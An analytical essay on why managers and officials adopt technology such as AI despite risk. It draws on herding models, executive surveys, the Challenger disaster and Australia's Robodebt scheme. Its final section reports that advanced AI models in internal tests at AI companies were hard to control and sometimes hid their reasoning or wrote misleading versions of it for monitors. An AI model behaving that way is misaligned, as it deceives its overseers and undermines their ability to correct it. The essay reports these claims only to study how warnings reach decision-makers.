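A more serious limitation is that the managers in the model care only about reputation. Moreno de Barreda calls investing in this case "pure cheap talk", because a bad investment can hurt managers only by making others think less of them. Real managers often own shares or receive profit-based bonuses, so they will copy a bad decision only if dissenting would hurt their reputation more than the decision would hurt them financially. The model also assumes that everyone finds out whether the investment was good even if nobody made it. In practice, if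 few hospitals have bought the X-ray tool, one that refuses may never learn what it missed, so refusing is safer than the model suggests.

### How the same worry delays adoption and then speeds it up

In the model, if the first manager had refused the tool, the second would have refused it too, even after a successful trial. Managers who worry about standing out therefore slow a technology's adoption while it is rare and speed it up once it is common.

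An invented example applies the decider's rule to show how large the change can be. An insurance manager is considering an AI claims system that has a 20% chance of failing badly. If it failed, there would be a 50% chance that people would blame the manager. No rival uses such a system yet, so the manager would gain 1 unit from looking modern and 1 unit from credit for the savings, but would lose 40 units if blamed for being the only one to fail. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × 40 = 4 units, which is more than the gain of 2, so the manager refuses.

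Three years later the system is no safer or more useful, but most rivals have it. The manager's bosses have started to ask why their company doesn't, which raises g from 1 to 3, and the manager would lose only 10 units from a failure that many companies share. The gain is now 4 and the expected loss is 1, so the manager adopts the system.

Safety evidence is also less likely to change the manager's decision now. At first, the manager would have adopted the system if a study had put the chance of failure below 10%, but three years later a study would have to put it above 80% to stop the adoption. Evidence is therefore more likely to influence such a decision if it is produced early.

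A forecaster should also be careful about treating a long list of customers as evidence that a product works. If fifty hospitals copied the first buyer, their purchases add no evidence beyond the first.

Managers can also copy for a better reason, because other people's decisions may reflect information they lack. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel's *Herding Through Booms and Busts* models investors who learn this way about a new technology of unknown quality. Copying is rational for each investor, but if the early information happens to be too optimistic, copying can produce an investment boom and then a bust. Comparing hired managers with people who run their own companies is one way to separate this motive from career worries. Owners have no employer to impress, so if they follow the crowd as quickly as hired managers do, career worries probably aren't the main reason.

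### Early and late adopters of civil service reform

The classic evidence that reasons for adoption change over time comes from American city governments. Between 1880 and 1935, many of them introduced civil service rules, under which cities appoint officials on merit instead of handing out jobs as political favours. Tolbert and Zucker (1983) found that where the reform spread gradually, without a legal requirement, a city's characteristics predicted early adoption but not late adoption. They concluded that the early cities adopted the reform to solve particular problems, and the later ones because it had become what people expected of a proper city government.

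If AI follows this pattern, a forecast based on need, such as a hospital's shortage of radiologists, should work well for the first adopters and poorly for the last.

But the evidence for the second half of the conclusion is indirect. City characteristics may have stopped predicting adoption because late adopters wanted to look respectable, because the reform had become cheaper, or because its benefits were by then well known. A later study, *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?*, followed 252 cities from 1900 to 1940 and found that state and city factors largely determined when and where reform happened, including state laws, the length of officials' terms, city size and the share of residents born abroad. These factors could still have mattered less towards the end of the period, but the result makes it harder to believe that most late adopters were simply copying.

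### What management fashions did for chief executives

Reputation can motivate adoption only if adopting improves it. Staw and Epstein (2000), in *What Bandwagons Bring*, tested this for 100 of the largest American industrial companies. They counted how often newspapers and magazines linked each company to three management fashions of the early 1990s: quality programmes, teamwork and employee "empowerment". Because press coverage might reflect only good publicity, they also used interviews from another study, which had identified 36 of the companies as serious users of total quality management, a set of methods for reducing defects.

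Companies associated with management fashions did not become more profitable over three, four or five years. But the executives and financial analysts who answer *Fortune* magazine's annual survey admired them more and rated them more innovative and better managed. Using total quality management raised a company's reputation by about 0.35 points between 1991 and 1995, on a scale where the average company scored 6.7. Press coverage improved a company's reputation even after Staw and Epstein controlled for whether it actually used the methods.

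The chief executives of these companies also received higher salaries and bonuses, even after controls for the company's size and profits, the make-up of its board and the chief executive's time in the job. Profits had little effect on salary and bonus. The fashions made no difference to long-term pay, which Staw and Epstein explain by saying that such pay usually depends on meeting performance goals. The pay plan can therefore help a forecaster judge how much a chief executive would gain from a fashionable AI project. A bonus set at the board's discretion gives more reason to follow a fashion than shares that pay out only if results improve.

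MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* reports a similar result for technology. Among 109 companies, those the press mentioned more often alongside fashionable systems, such as data warehouses or groupware, later scored higher for reputation.

Staw and Epstein did not measure motives, and they say that the higher pay may have been a lucky side effect. Their results also don't show that the methods were useless, because benefits in one factory can be too small to show up in the accounts of a huge company, and if all the companies in an industry improve together, they may earn no more than before. Abrahamson (1996) argues that managers also adopt fashions because they have real problems and hope to learn how to solve them.

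### Giving up value to meet a target

A manager can also lose standing by missing a target. For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 senior finance executives in late 2003 and interviewed 20 more. If their company looked likely to miss its quarterly earnings target, about 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and about 55% said they would delay a new project even if this meant a small sacrifice in value. In answer to a separate question, 78% said they would give up value to make earnings smoother from year to year.

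The survey also described a project that would return 16% a year to a company whose capital cost 12%. On average, the executives put the chance that the company would go ahead at 80% if it would still meet analysts' forecast, and at 59% if the project would make it miss.

More than three quarters said meeting targets helped the management team's outside reputation, while only 40% said it helped employees earn bonuses. One executive said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Companies with a chief executive under 60 were more likely to delay a project than those with an older one (59% versus 46%). This fits a worry about future jobs, although the difference is only weakly significant. Technology companies were more willing to delay than others (72% versus 53%).

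Many of the executives thought delaying a project would hurt the company less than missing a target, because investors punish a missed target severely. If they were right, shareholders who planned to sell soon might have preferred the delay too. Executives at private companies have no share price to protect, but they were just as willing to delay a project. About 70% of these private-company executives cited the terms of their loans as a reason to meet targets, so pressure from lenders may have replaced pressure from the stock market.

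An AI system's appeal to a manager depends on when it pays off. A system that costs a great deal this year and pays off in three years is easy to postpone, while one that lets a company leave vacancies unfilled this quarter is attractive. Like maintenance, testing a system before use costs money now, and cutting it may do no visible damage for years. A forecaster should therefore be wary of a safety budget that a manager can reduce without anyone else's approval.

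### Executives' jobs and the returns on AI

By 2026, many executives thought their own prospects depended on AI. Tilo (2026), in *AI-driven job insecurity hits the C-suite amid scaling concerns*, reports a survey of 300 top executives at large American and Canadian companies. Of these, 83% believed their ability to spread AI through the company already affected their performance evaluation and job security. Fewer, 61%, worried that failing to embed AI within two years could be fatal to the business.

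ADAPTOVATE, the consultancy that produced the survey, concluded that executives are more nervous for themselves than for their companies. But the two questions aren't comparable, since one is about performance reviews and the other is about the company failing. ADAPTOVATE also advises companies on this kind of change, so it benefits if executives feel they are falling behind.

In the same survey, 82% of respondents blamed slow progress on internal gatekeepers, including the people who control how the company oversees its models. An executive whose job depends on spreading AI has a reason to see a careful reviewer as an obstacle, as does a US military officer under the monthly progress figures that Hegseth introduced. ADAPTOVATE says companies now judge executives on whether their staff change how they work, which gives those executives a reason to judge staff by how much they use AI. Because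 use is easier to count than errors, high usage figures are poor evidence that the tools work well where a company sets usage targets.

Executives have also kept spending on AI without much sign of profit. In autumn 2025, Teneo, a firm that advises chief executives, surveyed more than 350 public-company CEOs. *CEOs Will Keep Spending On AI Despite Poor Returns* (Mousicos, 2025) reports that 68% planned to spend more on AI in 2026, although fewer than half of AI projects had returned more than they cost.

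By August 2026, 37% of respondents to the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. Over the same year, the share whose organisations were extending AI across the whole enterprise rose from 38% to 44%. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its effect significant, yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

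These are respondents' opinions, not figures from company accounts, and some respondents may not know how AI affected profits. Competition may also have forced companies to pass some of the gains on to customers. McKinsey sells advice on AI, so it has an interest in showing that most companies haven't yet worked out how to profit from it.

Managers react when AI becomes expensive. McWilliams (2026), in *EY Survey*, reports that in July 2026 a majority of senior leaders were reconsidering their approach because of the cost of tokens, the small pieces of text by which suppliers charge for AI use. Tinkoff and colleagues found that operating costs had constrained AI use at about a fifth of organisations, though most planned to invest more. The bills would matter less if fashion were the only reason for adopting AI. But managers who respond quickly to costs may still respond slowly to harm. A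 bill arrives every month and the finance department knows who ran it up, whereas a customer whom an AI system wrongly refuses may never learn why.

### Job cuts that companies expect AI to allow

A company that dismisses people before an AI system can do their work puts that work at risk. Surveys suggest that companies plan more of these cuts than they make. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 32% of respondents in one year expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the next year. A year later, about half that share, or roughly one in six, said such a reduction had happened, while 39% expected one in the coming year.

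The accounting and consulting firm KPMG asked 400 heads of large American companies about their plans. Lichtenberg (2026), in *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K*, reports that 53% were planning AI-related reductions in some areas, up from 35% a year earlier, yet 89% expected to employ more people overall within three years. Tim Walsh, KPMG's American chief executive, said "You've got to discount the percentages" when asked how these answers fitted together.

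Announcing cuts may improve an executive's standing more than making them, because it makes the company look modern and its costs look like they are falling. But executives may also have expected AI to improve faster than it did, or found the work harder to automate than they thought. A forecaster can't tell from these figures whether the systems could already do the work when the cuts came, and would need to compare the date of a particular layoff with the system's test results.

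### Cheap Chinese models

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that American companies were adopting Chinese AI models despite what the chairs consider a security risk. According to The Record, their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Companies can download and run these models themselves. The chairs said the models were popular because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. They warned that removing the models later would take years.

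The decider's rule predicts this choice. A manager who halves the company's AI bill gets the credit within months. If a hidden flaw in the model helps a foreign government years later, much of the damage may fall on other people, and investigators may struggle to trace it to one purchase.

But the companies may have considered the risk and judged it small. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers doesn't have to send data to China, and the chairs, who want to build up American models, have political reasons to stress the danger. A forecaster would need evidence that the managers believed the warnings before counting the case as disregard for safety. A better test would be whether they switch models when a customer, such as a federal agency, refuses to buy from companies that use Chinese ones. If they do, losing the contract mattered more to them than the warning.

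### Executives who say they would go slower

Other surveys suggest that executives will accept adopting technology more slowly. In December 2026 the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) reported that senior American leaders would accept higher overheads and slower rollouts to protect their companies' data, govern autonomous systems and depend less on a single supplier.

This only partly supports the safety-led account. Stolen data and dependence on one supplier hurt the company itself, so even a selfish manager would want to prevent them. Control over autonomous systems can also protect outsiders, depending on what the systems do. KPMG's survey shows a similar order of priorities. Lichtenberg reports that 56% of chief executives named cybersecurity as a challenge in rolling out AI, more than named ethics, data readiness or cost.

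Practice also seems to differ from these stated preferences. Three months earlier, a separate EY survey of senior AI executives (2026) found that organisations were deploying AI and autonomous systems rapidly and that their controls weren't keeping up. Both findings could be true if leaders had become more cautious since September, or if they would accept delay in principle but don't impose it on projects already under way.

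EY paid for both surveys and sells advice on managing technology risk, so either result could help it find clients. KPMG has a similar interest. Walsh called the cyber risk in companies' old systems "a multi-billion dollar business opportunity" for his firm. The answers may still be true, but these firms choose which questions to ask and which results to put in the headline.

### Why spending before profits can be sound

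Poor returns so far don't prove that executives are spending for the sake of their careers. Suppose a company runs ten AI trials at $1 million each. Seven fail completely, and three bring in $5 million each. Most of the projects lost money, but the company spent $10 million and received $15 million. The investment can therefore be good despite the finding that fewer than half of projects pay back, so a forecaster needs to know the size of the successes as well as their number.

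A company can also learn from early spending on AI. If it has tried AI on its own invoices, it knows which errors to expect and can expand its use of AI quickly when a better model appears. As with electric motors, the gains may come only after a company reorganises. Tinkoff and colleagues find that the companies with the largest gains from AI redesign their work around it. In Teneo's survey, 84% of the heads of the largest companies expected returns from AI initiatives to take more than six months.

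Institutional investors were less patient. Mousicos reports that 53% of the 400 in the same survey expected returns sooner than that. A chief executive whose shareholders want quick returns has a reason to announce results early, whether or not the investment was sound.

Sound investment and career-driven investment should look different after a failure. A company running experiments decides beforehand what to measure and closes the trials that do badly. An executive protecting their reputation has a reason to continue a failed project or change the measure of success. A forecaster can ask whether the company has ever stopped an AI project and what happened to the person who ran it.

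### What stated motives can prove

Executives may not know their own motives, and may not report them honestly if they do. People usually hide unflattering reasons, so an admission seems more credible than a boast. For this reason, Graham and colleagues suggest that their figures may understate how many companies sacrifice value to meet a target. But executives can also have reasons to be frank. *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, reports the researchers' suggestion that the executives may have wanted to draw attention to the market's obsession with short-term earnings.

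The response rate was only about 10%, which is normal for surveys of finance executives, but the most frustrated ones may have been more likely to answer. The questions about projects were also hypothetical. The survey is good evidence that many executives feel pressure to meet targets, but weaker evidence of how often they delay a good project because of it.

The AI surveys have the same weaknesses, and they provide even less evidence about harm. An executive who reports that AI affects their job security hasn't said that they would ignore a safety warning to keep their job. To find that out, a forecaster has to look at what managers do when their interests change but the system doesn't, for example when a company starts paying a manager for accuracy instead of usage. If the manager then tests the same tool for longer, career incentives had probably been shortening the trials.

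## How to check whether evidence of harm can reach and change the decision

In the decider's rule, p is the chance of harm as the decider sees it. A minister who has never heard that a system is dangerous will approve it for a very small gain, without knowingly trading away safety. So besides working out what each decider stands to gain or lose, a forecaster has to find out who knows about the danger, whether those people can tell the decider, and whether the decider could then stop the system.

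### Three explanations of what governments do

In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the political scientist Graham Allison (1968) argued that a government is a collection of large organisations and competing officials. Most people explain a surprising government action by asking what the government was trying to achieve, which Allison said treats it as one person with one set of goals. He proposed two other kinds of explanation to use alongside this one.

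His example was the Soviet Union's decision to put nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962. Someone who treats the government as a single reasoning actor asks which Soviet goal made the missiles a sensible choice. Someone who explains the decision by organisational routine asks which Soviet organisations produced each part of the operation and what procedures they already had for it. Someone who explains it by bargaining asks which officials took part, how much power each had, and what deals or misunderstandings led to the result.

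Allison compared this to watching a chess game on a screen that shows only the moves. One side's pieces might be moved by a single player trying to win, by several organisations each following a fixed routine for its own pieces, or by several players with different aims who bargain over every move. A viewer would assume the first. If the players are bargaining, the side might lose a knight and gain nothing, because the loss made one player's rook more important.

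Allison used the models to explain foreign policy, but each also gives a forecaster something different to look for when a public body is considering an AI system:

| How the decision comes about | What to look for | What a warning has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A single actor reasons towards a goal | The body's goals and its estimates of benefit and harm | Change the estimates |
| Organisations follow routines | Existing procedures, software, contracts and forms | Set off a step that already exists |
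| Officials bargain | Who takes part, what each wants and who can block the system | Reach someone who has the power to act and a reason to use it |

In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Barton Bernstein objects that even the revised 1999 edition of Allison's book on the crisis doesn't explain it and leaves some of the models' conceptual problems unresolved. As with electoral incentives, people can make any of the three models fit once they know the outcome, so a forecaster should choose one beforehand.

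### The O-rings on the space shuttle

On 28 January 1986 the American space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid-fuel booster rockets. Each of these joints had two rubber seals, called O-rings, with the second as a backup for the first.

Engineers had doubted the joint for more than eight years. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, a 1977 test showed that the joint opened under pressure, although its designers had expected it to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that year that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". In a 1978 memo that his branch chief signed, he warned that a leak could be catastrophic. He and the chief sent a second memo a year later. The Commission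 found no reply, and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, apparently never received copies.

In November 1981 the shuttle's second flight came back with an O-ring that hot gas had burned to a depth of 0.053 inches. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected gas to touch the rings. They responded by raising the amount of damage they considered acceptable. Flights continued even after Marshall's managers accepted in 1982 that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened, which meant that the failure of one ring could destroy the shuttle.

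After more damage in 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, placed a formal restriction on launches and then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know about the restriction or the waivers.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site might be about 26°F (−3°C) the next morning. Cold stiffens the rubber O-rings, so they take longer to fill a gap. The engineers presented their concerns to NASA in a teleconference that evening, and Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight. On that flight, a year earlier, a lot of soot had blown past the main seals.

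NASA's managers questioned the evidence. Soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers most opposed to the launch, admitted that he had no data to quantify the danger. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, one that might force NASA to wait until April.

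Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept objecting until they felt nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, reversed the recommendation. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Thiokol had muted its line during the discussion, so the NASA staff in Alabama and Florida didn't know Thiokol's engineers still objected.

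Thiokol normally had to show NASA that it was safe to fly. On the night before the Challenger launch, it had to show the opposite. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, later told the Presidential Commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he couldn't. Shifting the burden of proof can reverse a decision without any new evidence of danger.

The warning went no higher. Mulloy rang a more senior manager at about 11.30 that night to discuss bad weather in the area where ships would collect the used boosters, but didn't mention the O-rings, because he thought people at his level had settled the matter. The Commission concluded that the launch would have been highly unlikely if senior officials had known all the facts.

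### Why Vaughan rejected the idea of a gamble

In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the Challenger disaster resulted from a mistake. She studied NASA's decisions about the boosters from 1977 onwards, using interviews and an archive of more than 200,000 documents. By her reading of NASA's procedures, the managers whom the Commission had accused of breaking rules had followed them. Her conclusion contradicts what she calls the "amoral calculator" explanation, widely accepted at first, that the managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule.

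Vaughan calls the main process the normalisation of deviance. When a flight came back with a damaged ring, engineers first treated the damage as an increased risk. They looked for a cause, usually found one that seemed specific to that flight, fixed it, and declared the remaining risk acceptable. The next flights often had no damage, which seemed to confirm their judgement. When damage appeared again, they compared it with what they had already accepted, so each step looked small.

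They also had test results that seemed reassuring. Mason told the Commission that a ring still sealed after engineers cut a piece 0.125 inches deep out of it. The worst burn ever found on a main seal in this kind of joint was 0.053 inches deep, in 1981, so the rings appeared to have a large safety margin.

Money and schedules mattered in Vaughan's account too. NASA had won support for the shuttle by promising Congress that frequent flights would largely pay for it. But she argues that this pressure worked mainly by shaping what engineers and managers thought was reasonable, before they compared any costs and benefits. Their doubts about the joint grew, but stopping flights long enough to investigate it properly didn't seem like a serious option.

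NASA had reviews so that other people could intervene. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, so the reviewers relied on briefings from the people who worked on each one. For the boosters, those people had already decided that the risk was acceptable. The reviewers challenged their analysis, but they could only challenge what the briefings included.

Vaughan found similar habits during the teleconference. Some people who had useful information kept quiet because they hadn't worked on the boosters recently or thought it wasn't their place to speak. All but one of Thiokol's engineers expected more damage but not a disaster, and the one who feared a disaster said nothing. Nobody plotted temperature against damage for every flight until after the accident, when two investigators without engineering training did so and found a clear link between cold and damage.

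The decider's rule depends on the estimated chance of harm. NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch, while the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, estimated 1 in 100 from past performance. Suppose that a manager would certainly be blamed for a disaster and would lose 100 units. At NASA's figure the expected loss is 0.001 units, so almost any gain from launching on time outweighs it. Doubling the punishment would raise the expected loss only to 0.002 units, whereas correcting the estimate to Feynman's would raise it a thousandfold, to 1 unit.

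Vaughan therefore doubts that punishment has much effect where people think they are behaving normally. She prefers inspectors who visit often, because outsiders may notice what insiders have stopped seeing. She also cites research by Peter Grabosky on 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found evidence in only two that anyone had carefully weighed the costs and benefits. But such evidence is hard to obtain, because officials who make an embarrassing calculation have good reason not to keep a record of it.

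### The objection that the managers had a choice

In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (1998), the philosopher Robert Allinson accuses Vaughan of treating NASA's managers as parts of a machine that couldn't have done anything else. He argues that they had a choice that night and made it against the advice of the engineers who knew most about the joint. If they had put safety first, they would have required good evidence that the launch was safe, rather than proof from the engineers that it was dangerous. No rule prevented Mulloy from telling his superiors about the argument, and nobody told the crew.

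Allinson finds much of his evidence in Vaughan's own book. NASA's leaders had cut the budget for safety staff, reduced testing and ignored a warning from their own safety panel. They chose Thiokol's booster although it ranked last of four for design. The Presidential Commission's account of the contract supports him on this point, since the officials who chose Thiokol wrote that its lower cost mattered most.

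Feynman also rejected the reasoning behind the claim that the rings had strength to spare. He compared it to finding a crack a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge and concluding that the bridge is three times as strong as it needs to be. Engineers hadn't designed the rings to burn, so any burn was a sign that the design had failed.

Allinson goes too far in places. He writes that the engineers voted unanimously against launching, but Boisjoly testified that nobody polled him and that only he and one colleague kept objecting forcefully. And even if the managers should have known better, it doesn't follow that they knew. Hardy and Mulloy may have been badly wrong about the O-rings without believing they were gambling with seven lives.

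The two accounts are more compatible than Allinson allows, because each best explains a different decision. The leaders who promised Congress cheap, frequent flights and cut the safety budget were responding to incentives. The engineers and managers who worked under those decisions for years could then make an honest mistake. A forecaster who interviewed only the people on the teleconference might find no one trading safety for gain, and would miss that the leaders had done so a decade earlier.

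Dekker and Nyce (2013) argue in *There is safety in power, or power in safety* that safety research pays little attention to power, and that blaming an organisation's culture can hide conflicts of interest between the people in it. Many hospitals, for example, train junior staff to question surgeons. But a trainee surgeon still needs letters of recommendation from senior surgeons, so the training doesn't remove the reason to stay silent. When an institution says that anyone can raise concerns about its AI system, a forecaster should ask who decides whether the people who would raise them get promoted.

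### How Robodebt produced false debts

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to claim money back from people who had received welfare benefits. A Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes published its report in July 2023.

Australia pays these benefits every two weeks, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that time, but the tax office held figures for annual income. Robodebt's software divided the annual figure by the number of fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the two didn't match, the government asked the person to explain. If the person didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that might be several years old, the government could use the average to calculate a debt.

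Averaging a year's income across fortnights works only for people who earn the same amount all year. In an invented example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight and correctly reports no income. Averaging makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, she appears to have been overpaid A$450 each time, and the government demands A$5,850 that she doesn't owe.

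Robodebt was simple automation without machine learning. Anyone could have found the error with a pocket calculator, so a more transparent model wouldn't have prevented it. Officials had used averaging on a smaller scale before, but staff had usually done more to check each case. Automation removed most of those checks and left welfare recipients to prove that they owed nothing, much as Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the shuttle wasn't ready.

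When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of that from about 381,000 people. The Royal Commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

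### Why the warnings about Robodebt failed

In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that the law didn't allow debts based on averaging in this way. In early 2015, the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the proposal might need new legislation. When the proposal reached the Cabinet, it no longer mentioned averaging and said no new legislation was needed. The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed the Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the advice had changed. Morrison rejects that finding.

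More warnings followed once the scheme was running. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, who worked on the debts, told senior managers that the debts were wrong. The same year Terry Carney, a law professor on the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal against these rulings. An appeal would have risked a public ruling that applied to everyone, whereas the tribunal didn't publish decisions at Carney's level. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, criticised the scheme's fairness but didn't rule on whether it was legal. The Royal Commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's investigation.

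In 2018 a law firm advised the Department of Social Services that the practice was unlawful. The department left the advice as a draft and continued the practice. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had advised that it had no legal basis and a woman named Deanna Amato had sued.

Allison's model of government as a single rational actor fits this history poorly. A government that wanted to save money and had all this information in one place would hardly have spent four years collecting debts it would have to repay. Bargaining explains the start much better. The minister wanted savings and a reputation for being tough on welfare fraud, one department offered both, and the other dropped its objection after the wording changed. Routine helps explain why the scheme lasted, because thousands of letters went out each week without anyone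 deciding to send them, and a successful appeal closed only that case.

Neither explanation makes the officials innocent. By 2018 some of them had a lawyer's draft opinion and chose not to have it finalized. That is close to the knowing disregard that Vaughan didn't find at NASA, although an official who avoids a final answer can still claim not to have known. A forecaster should check whether an institution has ever asked in writing if its system is lawful and safe, and whether it received a final answer.

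### Why a company may avoid doing the calculation

Companies, like officials, can have reasons to leave a question open. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi reported an experiment in which almost 500 jury-eligible adults read about fatal accidents caused by a car's design. In some versions, the company had decided against a safer design after comparing its cost with the value of the lives it would save. In others, the company had made no such comparison.

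A company that follows society's rule has to make this comparison, but the mock jurors tended to punish companies for making it. They also tended to award higher damages against a company that put a higher value on a life, even though a higher value leads to safer cars. Viscusi suggested that jurors used the company's figure as a starting point for their award.

The result resembles the Ford Pinto case. As Vaughan describes it, Ford's officials valued a life at $200,000 and found that a safer design would cost far more than the accidents. When a document showing this calculation became public, many people took it as proof of a cold-blooded gamble. But one researcher who studied the case told Vaughan that Ford's staff may simply have thought they were doing good business.

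The decider's rule shows why a manager might avoid a risk analysis. Suppose an AI product has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident, and if it does, the manager has an even chance of being blamed and losing 20 units. The manager's expected loss is 0.02 × 0.5 × 20, or 0.2 units. A risk analysis would halve the chance of an accident. But if it also left a record that tripled the manager's loss from being blamed, the expected loss would rise to 0.01 × 0.5 × 60, or 0.3 units. A selfish manager would skip the analysis, making an accident twice as likely as it would have been with one.

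Viscusi's mock jurors read short descriptions and didn't deliberate for days, as real jurors might, and judges often reduce large awards. Companies can also lose in court because they failed to test. But the experiment still gives a forecaster a reason not to infer too much from missing documents. A company without a written risk assessment may not have considered the danger, or its lawyers may have considered it and advised against putting it in writing.

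### Whether officials act on evidence that reaches them

Two field studies measured what happens when evidence reaches public officials, and their results seem to conflict. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed 30 American cities that had together run 73 randomised trials with a team of behavioural scientists. Each trial tested a change to a letter, email or similar message, for example to get more people to pay a bill on time. The researchers later asked each city whether it had adopted the version it tested.

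Cities adopted the messages they had tested in trials in only 27% of cases, and they were not much more likely to keep a message when the evidence for it was strong. Prior use mattered most. Cities adopted the new wording 67% of the time if they had already been sending that kind of message before the trial, but only 12% of the time if the trial had introduced it. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to organisational inertia, because a better version of an existing letter goes out automatically, while someone has to find the staff and money to send a new one.

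*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports more encouraging results from experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors and other officials were willing to give up something of value to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs after seeing the results. In another, the researchers invited a randomly chosen group of mayors to a short session about evidence that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. More than a year later, the municipalities of mayors who had learned about this research were 10 percentage points more likely to be sending such letters.

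The studies' findings differ partly because they made different comparisons. The Brazilian experiment compared mayors who had heard the evidence with mayors who hadn't. The American study compared strong evidence with weak, since all the cities had results from their own trials. The Brazilian researchers also spoke directly to the person in charge, about a cheap policy that a mayor can simply order. In the American cities, lower-level staff had to make the change part of their daily work.

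The Brazilian study provides better evidence of cause and effect because mayors were invited at random. The American cities chose which messages to test, and there were only 73 trials. But the two sets of results are compatible, because news of a good study can change what a leader does and still have no effect if nobody has the job of acting on it.

Both studies concern good news about harmless letters. Evidence that an AI system is dangerous threatens a project that someone has already approved and perhaps announced, so officials will probably resist such evidence more. Inertia also favours a system that is already running. A hospital can ignore a bad report on its sepsis alarm by doing nothing, but switching the alarm off requires a meeting, a decision and a replacement. The report is more likely to change the decision if a committee already meets every month to review false alarms and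 has the authority to remove the alarm.

### Who is responsible for AI inside companies

Many companies have no such committee, or aren't sure who is in charge of it. *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says* (Sugue, 2026) describes a survey of 775 leaders in several countries by the Conference Board, a business research group. Nearly two-thirds said their organisations used AI in several functions or had built it deeply into daily work, but 37% said responsibility for leadership decisions about AI was inconsistent or unclear.

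Responsibility was clearer where companies used AI more. Among respondents whose organisations had highly integrated AI, 85% reported clear ownership or formal governance, compared with 26% of those whose organisations were still exploring it. Companies may sort out who is responsible as they gain experience, or those that sort it out early may find it easier to expand. Either way, responsibility tends to be least clear when a company is choosing its first systems, which is when a warning would be easiest to act on. Formal governance also doesn't guarantee that warnings get through, since they failed to at NASA despite its extensive governance.

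Two other findings in the same survey suggest that warnings may have more trouble reaching decision-makers in future. First, leaders have to review growing amounts of AI-generated work, and the Conference Board warns of fatigue and bottlenecks. NASA's reviewers had a similar problem with their 60 million parts. Second, 38% of respondents expected their organisations to have fewer middle managers, while only 4% expected fewer top executives. Middle managers can block bad news, as they did before the Challenger launch, but they also often understand a problem well enough to explain it to their superiors.

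Appointing a chief AI officer may not give anyone the power to act on evidence of harm. Hale (2026), in *Chief AI Officers are now a common sight in businesses*, reports a study finding that these executives often have little real power or independent responsibility. An officer without authority can make matters worse, because staff take their concerns to someone who can't act on them and other executives assume the concerns are being handled. A forecaster can ask whether the officer has ever stopped a project, or whether the job description mentions only promoting AI.

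### Staff warnings at AI companies

The companies that build the most capable models face the same question about their own staff. In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

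According to these sources, the most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If so, the evidence may be unreliable before any manager sees it, whereas at NASA the O-ring damage was visible when the boosters came back.

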